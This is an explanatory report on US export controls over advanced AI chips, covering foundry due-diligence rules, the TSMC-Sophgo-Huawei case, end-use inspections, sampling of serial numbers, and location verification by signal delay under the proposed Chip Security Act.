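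What happens to the nine old machines also matters, because a worn-out etching machine in Xi'an might still be very useful to a Chinese chipmaker nearby. Selling it there would be an in-country transfer that could need its own licence, so BIS has a reason to ask for the scrap certificate or the sale contract when it receives an application for replacements.

The annual list is a forecast. Because machines break unexpectedly, a sensible factory will ask for more parts than it expects to use, so BIS can't treat every difference between the list and the deliveries as suspicious. The list also doesn't show how the factory uses a machine, unless the licence requires reports on that.

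The Commerce Department runs both BIS and the American chip subsidy programme, so it can compare what a company tells each of them. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have all won subsidies for factories in the United States, and companies that take this money agree not to expand advanced production substantially in China for ten years. If a company reports no expansion to the subsidy office but asks BIS for enough equipment to enlarge a production line, it needs to explain the discrepancy.

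### A subsidised factory in Dresden

Governments outside China are also paying for chip factories, mostly to depend less on imports. The European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC) is building one in Dresden, Germany. TSMC owns 70 per cent of ESMC, and Bosch, Infineon and the Dutch chipmaker NXP own 10 per cent each. In August 2024 the European Commission approved €5 billion of German state aid for the project, about half its expected cost. ESMC planned to start production by the end of 2027 and eventually to process 40,000 wafers a month, using 28- to 12-nanometre technology.

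Suppose an American toolmaker receives an order from Dresden for 30 etching machines. Germany is not a D:5 country and none of the owners has a Chinese parent, so the order will usually need no BIS licence. The toolmaker's own checks then matter more, because no government reviewer will see the order before the machines ship.

The toolmaker should first check whether the machines suit the factory. Its engineers will know roughly how many etching machines a plant of this size needs, and whether the model ordered is useful for a 12-nanometre process. It would be odd for the Dresden factory to order a machine designed for 3-nanometre chips, or to place a second order for 30 machines a few months later without having announced an expansion.

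The toolmaker should then establish who will take delivery. A construction contractor or leasing company may buy equipment for a new factory, and either could have other customers. The toolmaker can reduce the risk of diversion by sending its own engineers to install the machines, as they normally would, and recording the serial numbers once the machines are in place.

Resale is harder to control. Used chipmaking equipment is widely traded, and a subsidised factory that attracts fewer orders than expected may have nearly new machines to sell. If a German broker buys an American-made machine, shipping it to China could require a licence even years after the original sale. The toolmaker can require notice of any resale in its sales contract. It may also learn of a resale when an unfamiliar customer requests spare parts for a machine whose serial number matches one it installed in Dresden.

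In 2026 BIS penalised Bosch, one of ESMC's owners, over shipments to Huawei. Those shipments had nothing to do with the Dresden factory, and Bosch has only a tenth of the shares, but a careful toolmaker would still ask who at ESMC approves the disposal of equipment.

Government subsidies can give auditors a list of a factory's machines from a source other than the factory or its suppliers. A ministry that pays for half of a factory will want invoices and a register of the assets it helped to buy, and it can require its consent before any of them are sold. The subsidy agreement needs to cover the machines for their working life. If it ends when the factory opens, the register may be out of date by the time auditors need it most.

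### How a foundry can serve the wrong customer

A customer sends a foundry the layout of a chip as a set of files. The foundry turns the files into masks, which work like stencils, and uses the masks to print the layout onto wafers that each hold dozens or hundreds of chips. It may package the finished chips itself or ship the wafers to another company for packaging.

The foundry knows the chip's area and the process used to make it, but it may not know what the chip does. Working out a processor's speed from its layout is difficult, and some contracts forbid foundries to analyse the design files, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. A customer could describe an AI chip as something slower. It could also order a modest die and have a packager join several of them into a powerful product. If the customer is a front for a listed company, the foundry can't rely on even a correct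 description of the chip, because listed companies usually need a licence to receive slow chips too.

#### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when a version of the foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei took full effect. Four years later the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI chip at the time, and found a die made by TSMC.

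The evidence pointed to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TSMC had made a chip for Sophgo that matched the one in the Huawei product. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo said that it had followed the law and had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

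In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping certain advanced chips used for AI to Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen of them were in China and two were in Singapore.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated the number at almost 3 million. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, joins two dies in one package, so 2 million dies would make about a million chips if none broke during packaging.

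Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The maximum can be twice the value of the transactions, so a penalty of that size would imply sales of at least $500 million. BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty since. TSMC has said that it cooperated with the investigation and that it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, presumably meaning direct sales.

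Whether TSMC broke the rules depends largely on what it knew. In its favour, it reported the problem itself, and Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it placed the orders. Against that, TSMC had manufactured Huawei's original Ascend 910 before 2020, so it could have compared the new design with that one. Sophgo was also a fairly small company to be buying millions of large AI dies. An investigator would want to know whether anyone at TSMC made the comparison, and what Sophgo said it would do with the dies.

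For part of this period, from November 2023, BIS required foundries to treat an order as a red flag if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. But a foundry that ships bare dies may never see the memory, and BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed its performance limits.

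### The foundry due-diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging (OSAT) company shipping a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and that its designer intended it for data centres. ArentFox Schiff points out that the presumption about data centres removes the exemption for slower chips not meant for them. The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers, so a company that later buys the finished chip classifies it in the ordinary way.

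The rule covers many ordinary products, because phones, cars and games consoles contain chips made with these processes. BIS therefore provided ways to overcome the presumption, based on who designed the chip or how many transistors it contains.

#### Trusted designers

A foundry can rely on an approved designer, which the US government has vetted and listed publicly. The first list had 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot join, because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

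Authorised designers have not been through this vetting. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and neither they nor their parent company may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also agree to give the foundry information about themselves. Every quarter, the foundry reports this information to BIS, along with the name and quantity of each controlled or presumed-controlled product it sold them. The foundry also completes a vetting form, which asks, for example, whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unexplained "yes" is a red flag that the foundry must resolve before it goes ahead.

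Foundries do not have to file these quarterly reports for approved designers, so an investigator looking into an approved designer's order will depend more on the foundry's own files.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant authorised status to be temporary, and first set 13 April 2026 as the date after which a designer would also need to have applied for approval. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved this to 31 December 2026 and estimated that the extra time would lead to 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. After that date, an applicant keeps its status for only 180 days from when it applied. Read literally, this rule means that a designer that applied on 1 June 2026 and is still waiting at New Year will lose its status immediately, because its 180 days ran out in November. Foundries should ask their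 authorised designers for the filing date as well as a copy of the application.

#### Counting transistors

The alternative is to show that the chip has too few transistors to be an advanced AI chip. Either the foundry packages it outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or an approved packager does so. That company then certifies the total number of transistors in the finished package. BIS approved 24 packagers at the start, including TSMC, Samsung and Taiwan's ASE.

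The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. It rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, but only if the package contains no high-bandwidth memory. BIS's introduction to the rule does not mention 2028, so exporters would need to check the regulation itself before shipping a chip with between 35 and 40 billion transistors that year.

Nobody has to count real transistors. The foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, and adds up the results for all the dies in the package. A typical 7-nanometre process fits in about 91 million per square millimetre:

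30 billion ÷ 91 million ≈ 330 square millimetres

Today's lithography machines can print a single die of up to about 858 square millimetres, which would hold some 78 billion transistors at 7 nanometres. The limit therefore allows phone and car processors but excludes most of the large dies used to train AI models.

BIS chose these measures because companies in the supply chain can check them. The foundry knows which process it used and the packager can see how many dies went into the package, so neither has to trust what the customer says about the chip's speed. But the transistor count only approximates speed. A 250-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 1,600 has a performance density of 6.4, which puts it in 3A090.a if its designer meant it for data centres. At 7 nanometres, it would have fewer than 23 billion transistors. A foundry that knows the chip's real performance figures therefore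 can't safely rely on the count.

### What changed in November 2026

The January 2025 rule left a loophole for front companies. A Chinese company could set up a chip design firm in Singapore or Malaysia, keep its chip below 30 billion transistors and use an approved packager, all without US officials having to review the order.

Under the November 2026 rule, foundries and packagers can no longer use the transistor count for some designers. These are designers located in a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five added countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in such a country, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times. These designers can rely only on approved or authorised status, and without it the foundry has to meet the licence requirements for an advanced AI chip.

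Companies from the five added countries don't qualify for authorised status, so a designer there has to apply for approval. Chinese designers can't get authorised status or approval, so they need a licence or have to use an older manufacturing process.

TSMC acted within a day. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported on 20 November that the company would halt some work at 16 nanometres and below unless customers obtained US licences. Chinese designers would mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

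The Taiwanese government plans to align its export controls with the American foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with the United States, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). If it does, a foundry that ships to a front company could also face charges in Taiwan, where prosecutors can search its offices in a way that BIS cannot.

### One design under both versions

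Suppose a design company in Singapore, whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai, wants a chip for inspecting products on factory lines. A Taiwanese foundry will make it at 7 nanometres. The chip has one die of 250 square millimetres and uses ordinary memory.

250 × 91 million = 22.75 billion transistors

In March 2026 the chip's manufacturing process triggers the presumption that it belongs in 3A090.a. The designer is neither approved nor authorised, and can't become either because its parent is Chinese. But an approved packager in Taiwan will package the chip, and certifies that it has 22.75 billion transistors. That is below 30 billion, so the presumption no longer applies. If the foundry has no other reason to think the chip belongs in 3A090.a, it can ship the chip to Singapore without a licence for an advanced AI chip.

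If the designer asks for two of the dies in each package, the count becomes 45.5 billion, which is over every limit in the rule, including the one for 2029. The presumption still applies, and the shipment needs a licence because the parent company is in Shanghai. BIS accepts a count only from the foundry or an approved packager so that the designer cannot have a less careful company join the dies later.

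In December 2026 the single-die version also fails, although the chip is unchanged, because the packager's count no longer matters for a designer in Singapore with a Chinese parent. The table compares this designer with others ordering the same single-die chip for delivery to a factory in Penang. None of them has approved status.

| Designer | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In Singapore, parent in Shanghai | Transistor count is enough | Needs a licence and cannot seek approval |
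| In Penang, Malaysian-owned | Transistor count is enough | Must win approval, or the shipment needs a licence |
| In Osaka, Japanese-owned | Transistor count or authorised status | Transistor count or authorised status |
| In Osaka, parent in Shanghai | Transistor count is enough | Needs a licence and cannot seek approval |

Before November 2026, a failed count would have triggered the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for the Malaysian company, but BIS was not enforcing that requirement. Malaysia is now one of the countries for which advanced AI chips need a licence, so the presumption has real consequences there.

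BIS also closed one possible way round this. At least under the 2025 text, the licence exception for chips in manufacturing, described in the first section, covers the most powerful class of chips only if an approved or authorised designer created them, so a foundry couldn't use it to send the Malaysian company's chips to a Penang assembler.

The new rule requires either the designer in Penang to describe its owners to the US government or the foundry to apply for a licence. If the designer is secretly working for Huawei, this gives officials a chance to notice warning signs, such as a company with six employees ordering 100,000 processors. A convincing front company could still get through, as it could with any ownership check, but it would have to lie to the government as well as to a supplier that wants its business.

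### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents most of the American industry and many foreign chipmakers, sent BIS a list of objections in March 2025. BIS doesn't seem to have answered them one by one, so its reply has to be inferred from the reasons it gave for the rules.

The broadest complaint is that the presumption covers chips that are clearly not AI processors. The association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, and it has a strong case. The most advanced process planned for Dresden, at 12 nanometres, fits roughly 34 million transistors per square millimetre, so even the largest printable die would hold only about 29 billion. A single-die chip from that process would still need a trusted designer or a certified transistor count. BIS would presumably answer that packagers can join small dies together. The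 association anticipated this and offered to limit the exemption to chips without high-bandwidth memory or direct connections between dies, which seems a reasonable compromise.

The association made a similar request for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. These usually yield a few hundred dies of each design, far too few for an AI data centre, and the association suggested an allowance of 600 dies or ten wafers per customer. BIS has more reason to resist this request, because a few hundred prototypes would let a concealed customer prove that its design works before ordering millions. Quarterly reporting of prototypes might be enough to catch such a customer without requiring a licence for each batch.

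A foundry may need the packager's certificate before it ships the wafers, when the packager has not yet packaged anything and can certify only the plan. The association wanted BIS to drop the certificate for shipments to approved packagers. It would be safer to keep the certificate and have the packager confirm the count after packaging, because a dishonest customer could add a second die after the plan is certified.

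Foundries also fill empty areas of a chip with dummy transistors, which only keep the surface even during manufacturing. The association asked BIS to exclude them from the count. But the published formula bases the count only on the area and the process, so excluding them would require changing the formula and relying on someone's estimate of which transistors are functional.

The association asked for wholly owned subsidiaries of approved American companies to share their parents' status, and this request has become more urgent since November. An American company with a design office in Singapore now needs to know whether the office counts as approved, because an unapproved office can no longer use the transistor count.

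South Korean packagers fear losing business. 이 reports that six of the 24 companies on the original approved list are South Korean, and that small designers in South-East Asia used them because the designers had no approved status of their own. Those designers may now wait for a licence, move to an older process or give up the project. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the change by saying it gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

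That oversight is useful only if BIS acts on what it receives. BIS expected the January 2025 rule to produce 375 extra licence applications a year, in addition to the quarterly reports, and the November amendment will add more. A member of the House of Representatives has already called on the government to enforce the foundry rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

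## Inspecting a site and verifying it from a distance

The Johor licence limits how many chips the operator may have, where it may keep them and who may use them. To check compliance, BIS can send an inspector or collect evidence from the site remotely. Both methods are better at detecting missing chips than at identifying who uses the chips over a network.

### End-use checks

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. It carries out a pre-licence check while the application is under review, to find out whether the buyer exists and could plausibly use the goods. At a data centre in Johor, for example, the inspector would look at the building's power and cooling and ask the operator about its tenants. BIS carries out a post-shipment verification after delivery, when the inspector can look for the servers.

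The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks. BIS processes about 30,500 licence applications a year, so it visits the buyer before deciding in fewer than one case in 500. The total covers every kind of controlled good, and most of the visits did not involve AI chips.

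Export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, did about 88 per cent of the end-use checks. Other embassy staff and agents on short trips from the United States generally do the rest.

These officers have no police powers abroad. They need the operator to let them in and the host government to allow American officials to inspect companies on its territory. Many governments do so routinely. China expects each request to go through its Ministry of Commerce, whose officials come along on the visit. An inspection clause in the licence can secure the operator's consent in advance, but it does not bind the Malaysian government.

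Avellar and Grunewald describe how an inspection of AI chips should work. Before the visit, the operator sends the licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the receiving logs and the names of the staff who will meet the inspector. During the visit, the inspector compares the list with the hardware and takes photographs that record the time and place. The final report lists any discrepancies and the operator's explanations.

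The best starting point for an inspection is the supplier's list of the serial numbers it shipped. The operator's list is not enough on its own, because the inspector would not notice if a chip left off it was missing. BIS has figures from licence applications and export filings, but these show how many chips went to a site over the years, not how many should be there today. Even without serial numbers, a visit can reveal a problem, such as a building that supposedly received 1,000 chips but has room for only 200.

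#### What follows a refusal

If a buyer refuses a pre-licence check, BIS can deny the licence. It has less leverage after shipment, so in October 2022 it adopted a policy with deadlines. If the host government has not allowed a check within 60 days of the request, BIS can begin putting the company on the Unverified List. Suppliers then can't use licence exceptions for that company, and they need a signed statement from it before sending goods that require no licence. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS can move the company to the much stricter Entity List.

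BIS has used the policy. It added 63 parties to the Unverified List in 2023, including 31 in China that had failed to schedule checks in time, according to testimony by Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official. The threat seems to have worked, at least at first. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023), the head of BIS enforcement credited the policy with making China more receptive to checks.

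The policy can hurt a company that wanted the inspection but whose government blocked it. Investigators should therefore check why a company is on the Unverified List, because the listing may reflect a delay by officials and is not a finding of diversion.

### Officers and money

BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If those 12 did all the checks credited to export control officers that year, each averaged about 135, or more than two a week. At that pace, an officer can confirm that a company exists and see some of its equipment, but can hardly spend two days testing servers.

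The number of enforcement officials overseas has since grown to 25, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony by the head of BIS to a House committee. Kessler asked for 65. The request would expand the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and raise its budget from $122 million to $301 million. Kessler told the committee that the unit's officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

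*BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg) reports that the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for all of BIS for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The 2026 budget was $235 million (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The administration had asked for $303 million for 2026, so anyone planning a project can't assume that Congress will pay for all 65 officers.

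Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Penalties reached about $324 million in 2025, but $95 million came from one settlement with the software company Cadence. Income that depends on a few large cases is an unreliable basis for a staffing plan. A better argument for funding more agents is that visiting a large data centre takes time, and 25 people can't make many visits.

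Money alone may not be enough for BIS. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau has no long-term workforce plan and last did bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016. GAO counted 585 funded positions at BIS in 2024, up from 403 in 2013.

### How many serial numbers to check

An inspector should count all 125 servers, which takes about an hour. But a count won't show whether someone has replaced the H100s inside a server with weaker chips or borrowed servers from another hall for the day. The inspector has to check serial numbers to detect either, and checking all 1,000 chips would take far longer.

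A random sample is usually enough. Suppose a tenth of the chips are missing. The chance that the first serial number on the inspector's list belongs to a chip that is present is 0.9. The chance that this is true of all 29 numbers in a sample is:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If 10 per cent of the chips are missing, a random sample of 29 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. The same method gives the sample size needed if a different share is missing.

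| Share of chips missing | Serial numbers needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5 |
| 20 per cent | 14 |
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |

The number of chips at a site has little effect on how many an inspector needs to check. A sample of 29 works about as well for 100,000 chips as for 1,000. Finding a 1 per cent gap among the 1,000 chips in Johor would mean checking about 258 serial numbers, compared with 299 at a very large site.

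How the inspector chooses the sample matters much more. They should pick serial numbers from the shipping list and ask to see each of those chips. If they choose from the racks, they will only pick chips that are there and won't discover any that are missing. They should also keep the choice secret until they arrive.

The sampled chips also have to be spread across different servers. Chips usually go missing a whole server at a time, so reading all eight serial numbers in each of four servers gives 32 numbers but an effective sample of only four. If a tenth of the servers are missing, checking four has only about a one in three chance of finding a missing one.

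A chip may be missing because it failed and was returned to the manufacturer, so its absence does not prove diversion. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which found that about 0.45 per cent a year needed physical replacement. At that rate, four or five of the Johor chips might go back each year, and the operator should have the paperwork. Even if all 29 chips in a sample are present, a few others could easily be missing.

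### When somebody stages the inventory

The calculation is valid only if inspectors would notice that a sampled chip is missing. If someone has put a replica with the right number in its place, checking 299 numbers is no better than checking five.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China unlawfully through companies in South-East Asia. One of the men co-founded the company and sat on its board. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

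According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The replicas came in repackaged boxes and carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. During an inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Though only allegations, these are examples of what inspectors need to guard against.

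Inspectors should first check the identity of everyone who attends. They can compare each person's documents with the names the operator sent beforehand and ring the law firm on a number found independently. They should then check the labels for signs that someone has peeled them off or reprinted them.

Above all, the inspector should test whether the equipment works. They might choose a server at random and ask the operator to switch it on and run a short program the inspector has brought. Advanced AI chips also contain a unique secret key. The inspector can send the chip a random number to sign with that key, then check the signature, which is much harder to fake than a sticker, against the manufacturer's records.

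Testing is slow, so an inspector might read the labels on the whole sample and test only some of the machines. The number to test depends on what share of the servers are suspected to be replicas. If every server in the hall is a replica, testing one is enough. If a tenth are, the inspector needs to test 29 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. An inspector who relies on visual checks that catch only half the replicas needs to examine 59 for the same chance.

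### Checking without a visit

Because BIS can't visit every site often, Avellar and Grunewald assess several cheaper methods that BIS or an accredited auditor could use. The table gives their ratings alongside those for an ordinary inspection.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
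| Auditor-directed video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location by signal delay | High | Not invasive |
| Audit of computing capacity | Medium | Relatively invasive |

"High" means that even a well-funded buyer with government backing would struggle to evade the method. These ratings, like those for customer checks, are based on judgement.

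#### Video

Nuclear inspectors have long used cameras to watch sites between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency seals its cameras in containers that reveal tampering. An auditor in Johor could similarly use fixed cameras that sign their footage electronically to prove which device recorded it. Each camera should be in view of another, so that anyone who covers one is recorded by the other.

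In a walkthrough, one of the operator's employees carries the camera and the auditor tells them where to go. This suits a site that has no fixed cameras, or one where another check has raised a concern. The auditor might ask the employee to turn left, open the third rack and hold up a piece of paper with a code the auditor just read out.

Unexpected instructions like these make it harder to play a recording, but they are less reliable than they used to be because AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Even when the video is real, the auditor can't touch anything, so a good replica with a blinking light might pass a video walkthrough but would fail if an inspector ran a test program on it. "Medium" therefore seems fair.

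Cameras show only the places where they are installed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities, and they missed a secret weapons programme. A camera in a Johor data centre can likewise confirm that the declared chips are there, but it won't show a second batch in an undeclared warehouse.

#### Random return requests

BIS could instead pick serial numbers at random and tell the operator to send those chips to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chips and send them back. If a chip arrived late or not at all, BIS would investigate.

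An established courier would have to carry the chips, so that there is a record of where the journey began. BIS would also need a central register of serial numbers and owners, secure storage, and staff who can recognise a chip labelled with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the cost by starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

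The high rating depends heavily on the deadline. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so 48 hours could be enough for someone to pull a chip out of a server in Shenzhen, fly it back and hand it to a courier in Johor. Doing this for one chip is easy, but doing it for 29 at once is risky, because each chip has to pass through customs and each leaves a server in China out of action. Requesting chips in large, unpredictable batches would therefore work better than regularly requesting one at a time.

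Such batches are also a bigger burden on an honest operator. To take one H100 out of an eight-chip server, the operator usually has to switch off the whole server. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald propose. In newer racks such as the GB200, the chips sit on shared boards, so the operator would probably have to send the whole board.

### Measuring location by signal delay

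A chip can also help to show where it is, because no signal can reach it and come back faster than physics allows. The method works as follows:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km in both directions together, so the chip can be no more than 1,000 km away:

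200 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer than that. Cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the chip takes time to sign its reply, all of which make it seem farther away than it is.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a reply that arrives in 10 milliseconds can't have come from there. Even over a special link that carried signals at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, a reply from Shenzhen would take more than 17 milliseconds.

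A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark server in Singapore shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km, an area that includes Jakarta as well as Johor. A one-millisecond reply narrows the distance to 100 km, which still includes Singapore, Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam. Using several landmarks in different cities would narrow the area further, but not to a particular building. If the operator moved some servers across town to a company with a Chinese parent, the delay would hardly change.

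A slow reply by itself proves little about where a chip is. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply might be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a congested connection. An operator could also deliberately delay replies to hide a chip's location. BIS should therefore treat repeated slow replies as a failed check that needs a follow-up visit.

#### How someone could fool it

Relaying the landmark's message from Johor to a chip in Shenzhen doesn't work, because the extra distance delays the reply. A cheat would have to get the correct answer from somewhere near the landmark. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the chip's private key as the main security problem. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer in Johor, which would answer on behalf of a chip in China. A cheat could also take over a landmark server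 and falsify the times.

A more ordinary problem is that some chips may not respond. The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it can't track servers in a warehouse or on a ship. A smuggler can also keep the chips away from the landmarks. BIS would notice the missing responses only if it had a register of chips that should respond. If 970 of the 1,000 chips registered in Johor responded, the operator would have to explain the other 30.

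Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with what the chips sell for. Developers have already built a basic version for the H100. The high rating looks reasonable for installed chips with secure keys, but it doesn't cover chips in transit from the factory to the rack.

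### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence tool in December 2025. It uses server data and communication delays to estimate where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It was initially optional for customers.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use the tool. These are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and the operator in Johor would probably be one. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far, about a sixth of the number that Humain alone has said it wants to buy. Nvidia also visits customers itself after shipping chips.

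The requirement should make it harder for a cloud company to lose track of its chips, or to pretend that it has. It will do less about a front company posing as another kind of business, such as a university supplier or an engineering firm. It also depends on the customer running the software. An auditor should ask the operator for the Fleet Intelligence record and compare the number of chips in it with the number delivered, because chips that never appear in the record deserve the most attention.

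Nvidia also wants to keep selling to these customers, so BIS would be wise to check some of the results itself.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the House in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

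The Chip Security Act then became part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, listed the Act among its contents. The defence bill was not yet law on 9 December. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the text that day before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days.

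The wording of the Chip Security Act has changed, so companies should work from the final text. The version the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published in August 2025 would give the Commerce Department a year to require that chips have a mechanism for verifying their location before anyone exports, reexports or transfers them within a foreign country. Read literally, that would cover old chips when an owner resells them, as well as new ones. As introduced, the bill also included a duty to report tampering or diversion, according to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025*.

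The bill's August text called for whatever technology was "feasible and appropriate" at the time, which would not necessarily be one based on signal delays. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from the previous month, would also have accepted regular site audits, or certificates from American companies that kept secure control of their chips.

#### Can chipmakers do it?

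The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had said in private that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

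Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than either statement. Nvidia now requires a location tool for some customers, so it is hard to defend calling such tools "infeasible". The word "untested" is still partly fair, because a tool that works for cooperative customers might fail against a government trying to extract keys from the chips.

#### Security and privacy

Nvidia has publicly objected, saying that chips should contain "no backdoors", "no kill switches" and "no spyware". A feature that lets an outsider contact a chip could give attackers a way in, and a flaw in that feature might affect hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

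*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, replies that the bill forbids kill switches. This overstates the passage it quotes, which rules out reading the bill as requiring features such as a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a permitted area) but does not forbid manufacturers from adding them. The passage does answer the claim that the bill would force kill switches on the industry.

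A chip that only signs a random number is at much lower risk of attack than one that accepts commands, so the software should do as little as possible. Outside researchers should be able to test it before chipmakers install it widely.

Customers may also worry about what a location system reveals. A delay measurement gives only an approximate location and does not access their data or models. If the data centre's address is already on the licence, the measurement reveals little new. A central register would be more sensitive because it would show how many chips each company owns and when they are running, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know.

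Foreign buyers may object even to a secure system. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, and other governments may not want equipment in public data centres to report to an American company. CAIS Action Fund argues that the United States could export more chips if it could check where they went, and that this would help American companies overall. That is plausible, but it depends on BIS relaxing other restrictions in return.

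### Checking what customers use

Even if every chip in Johor replies within one millisecond and an inspector finds all 125 servers in working order, the operator could still be renting 900 of the chips to a company in Beijing. The customer's location doesn't affect the reply time, which depends on the distance between the chip and the landmark.

Tracking the customer's internet connection would not solve this, because a user in Beijing can connect through a computer in Singapore. Section 744.24 also depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, regardless of where the user is. An auditor has to combine the ownership checks described earlier with evidence of how much computing power each customer gets.

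Avellar and Grunewald call the second part a compute provisioning audit. The cloud company collects its records of which chips it assigned to which customer, along with bills and usage data, and works out how much computing each customer did:

Total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the customer achieves. If the operator hasn't measured it, an auditor can estimate it from electricity use or assume a typical figure. The company would total each customer's results and report them twice a year to BIS or an auditor.

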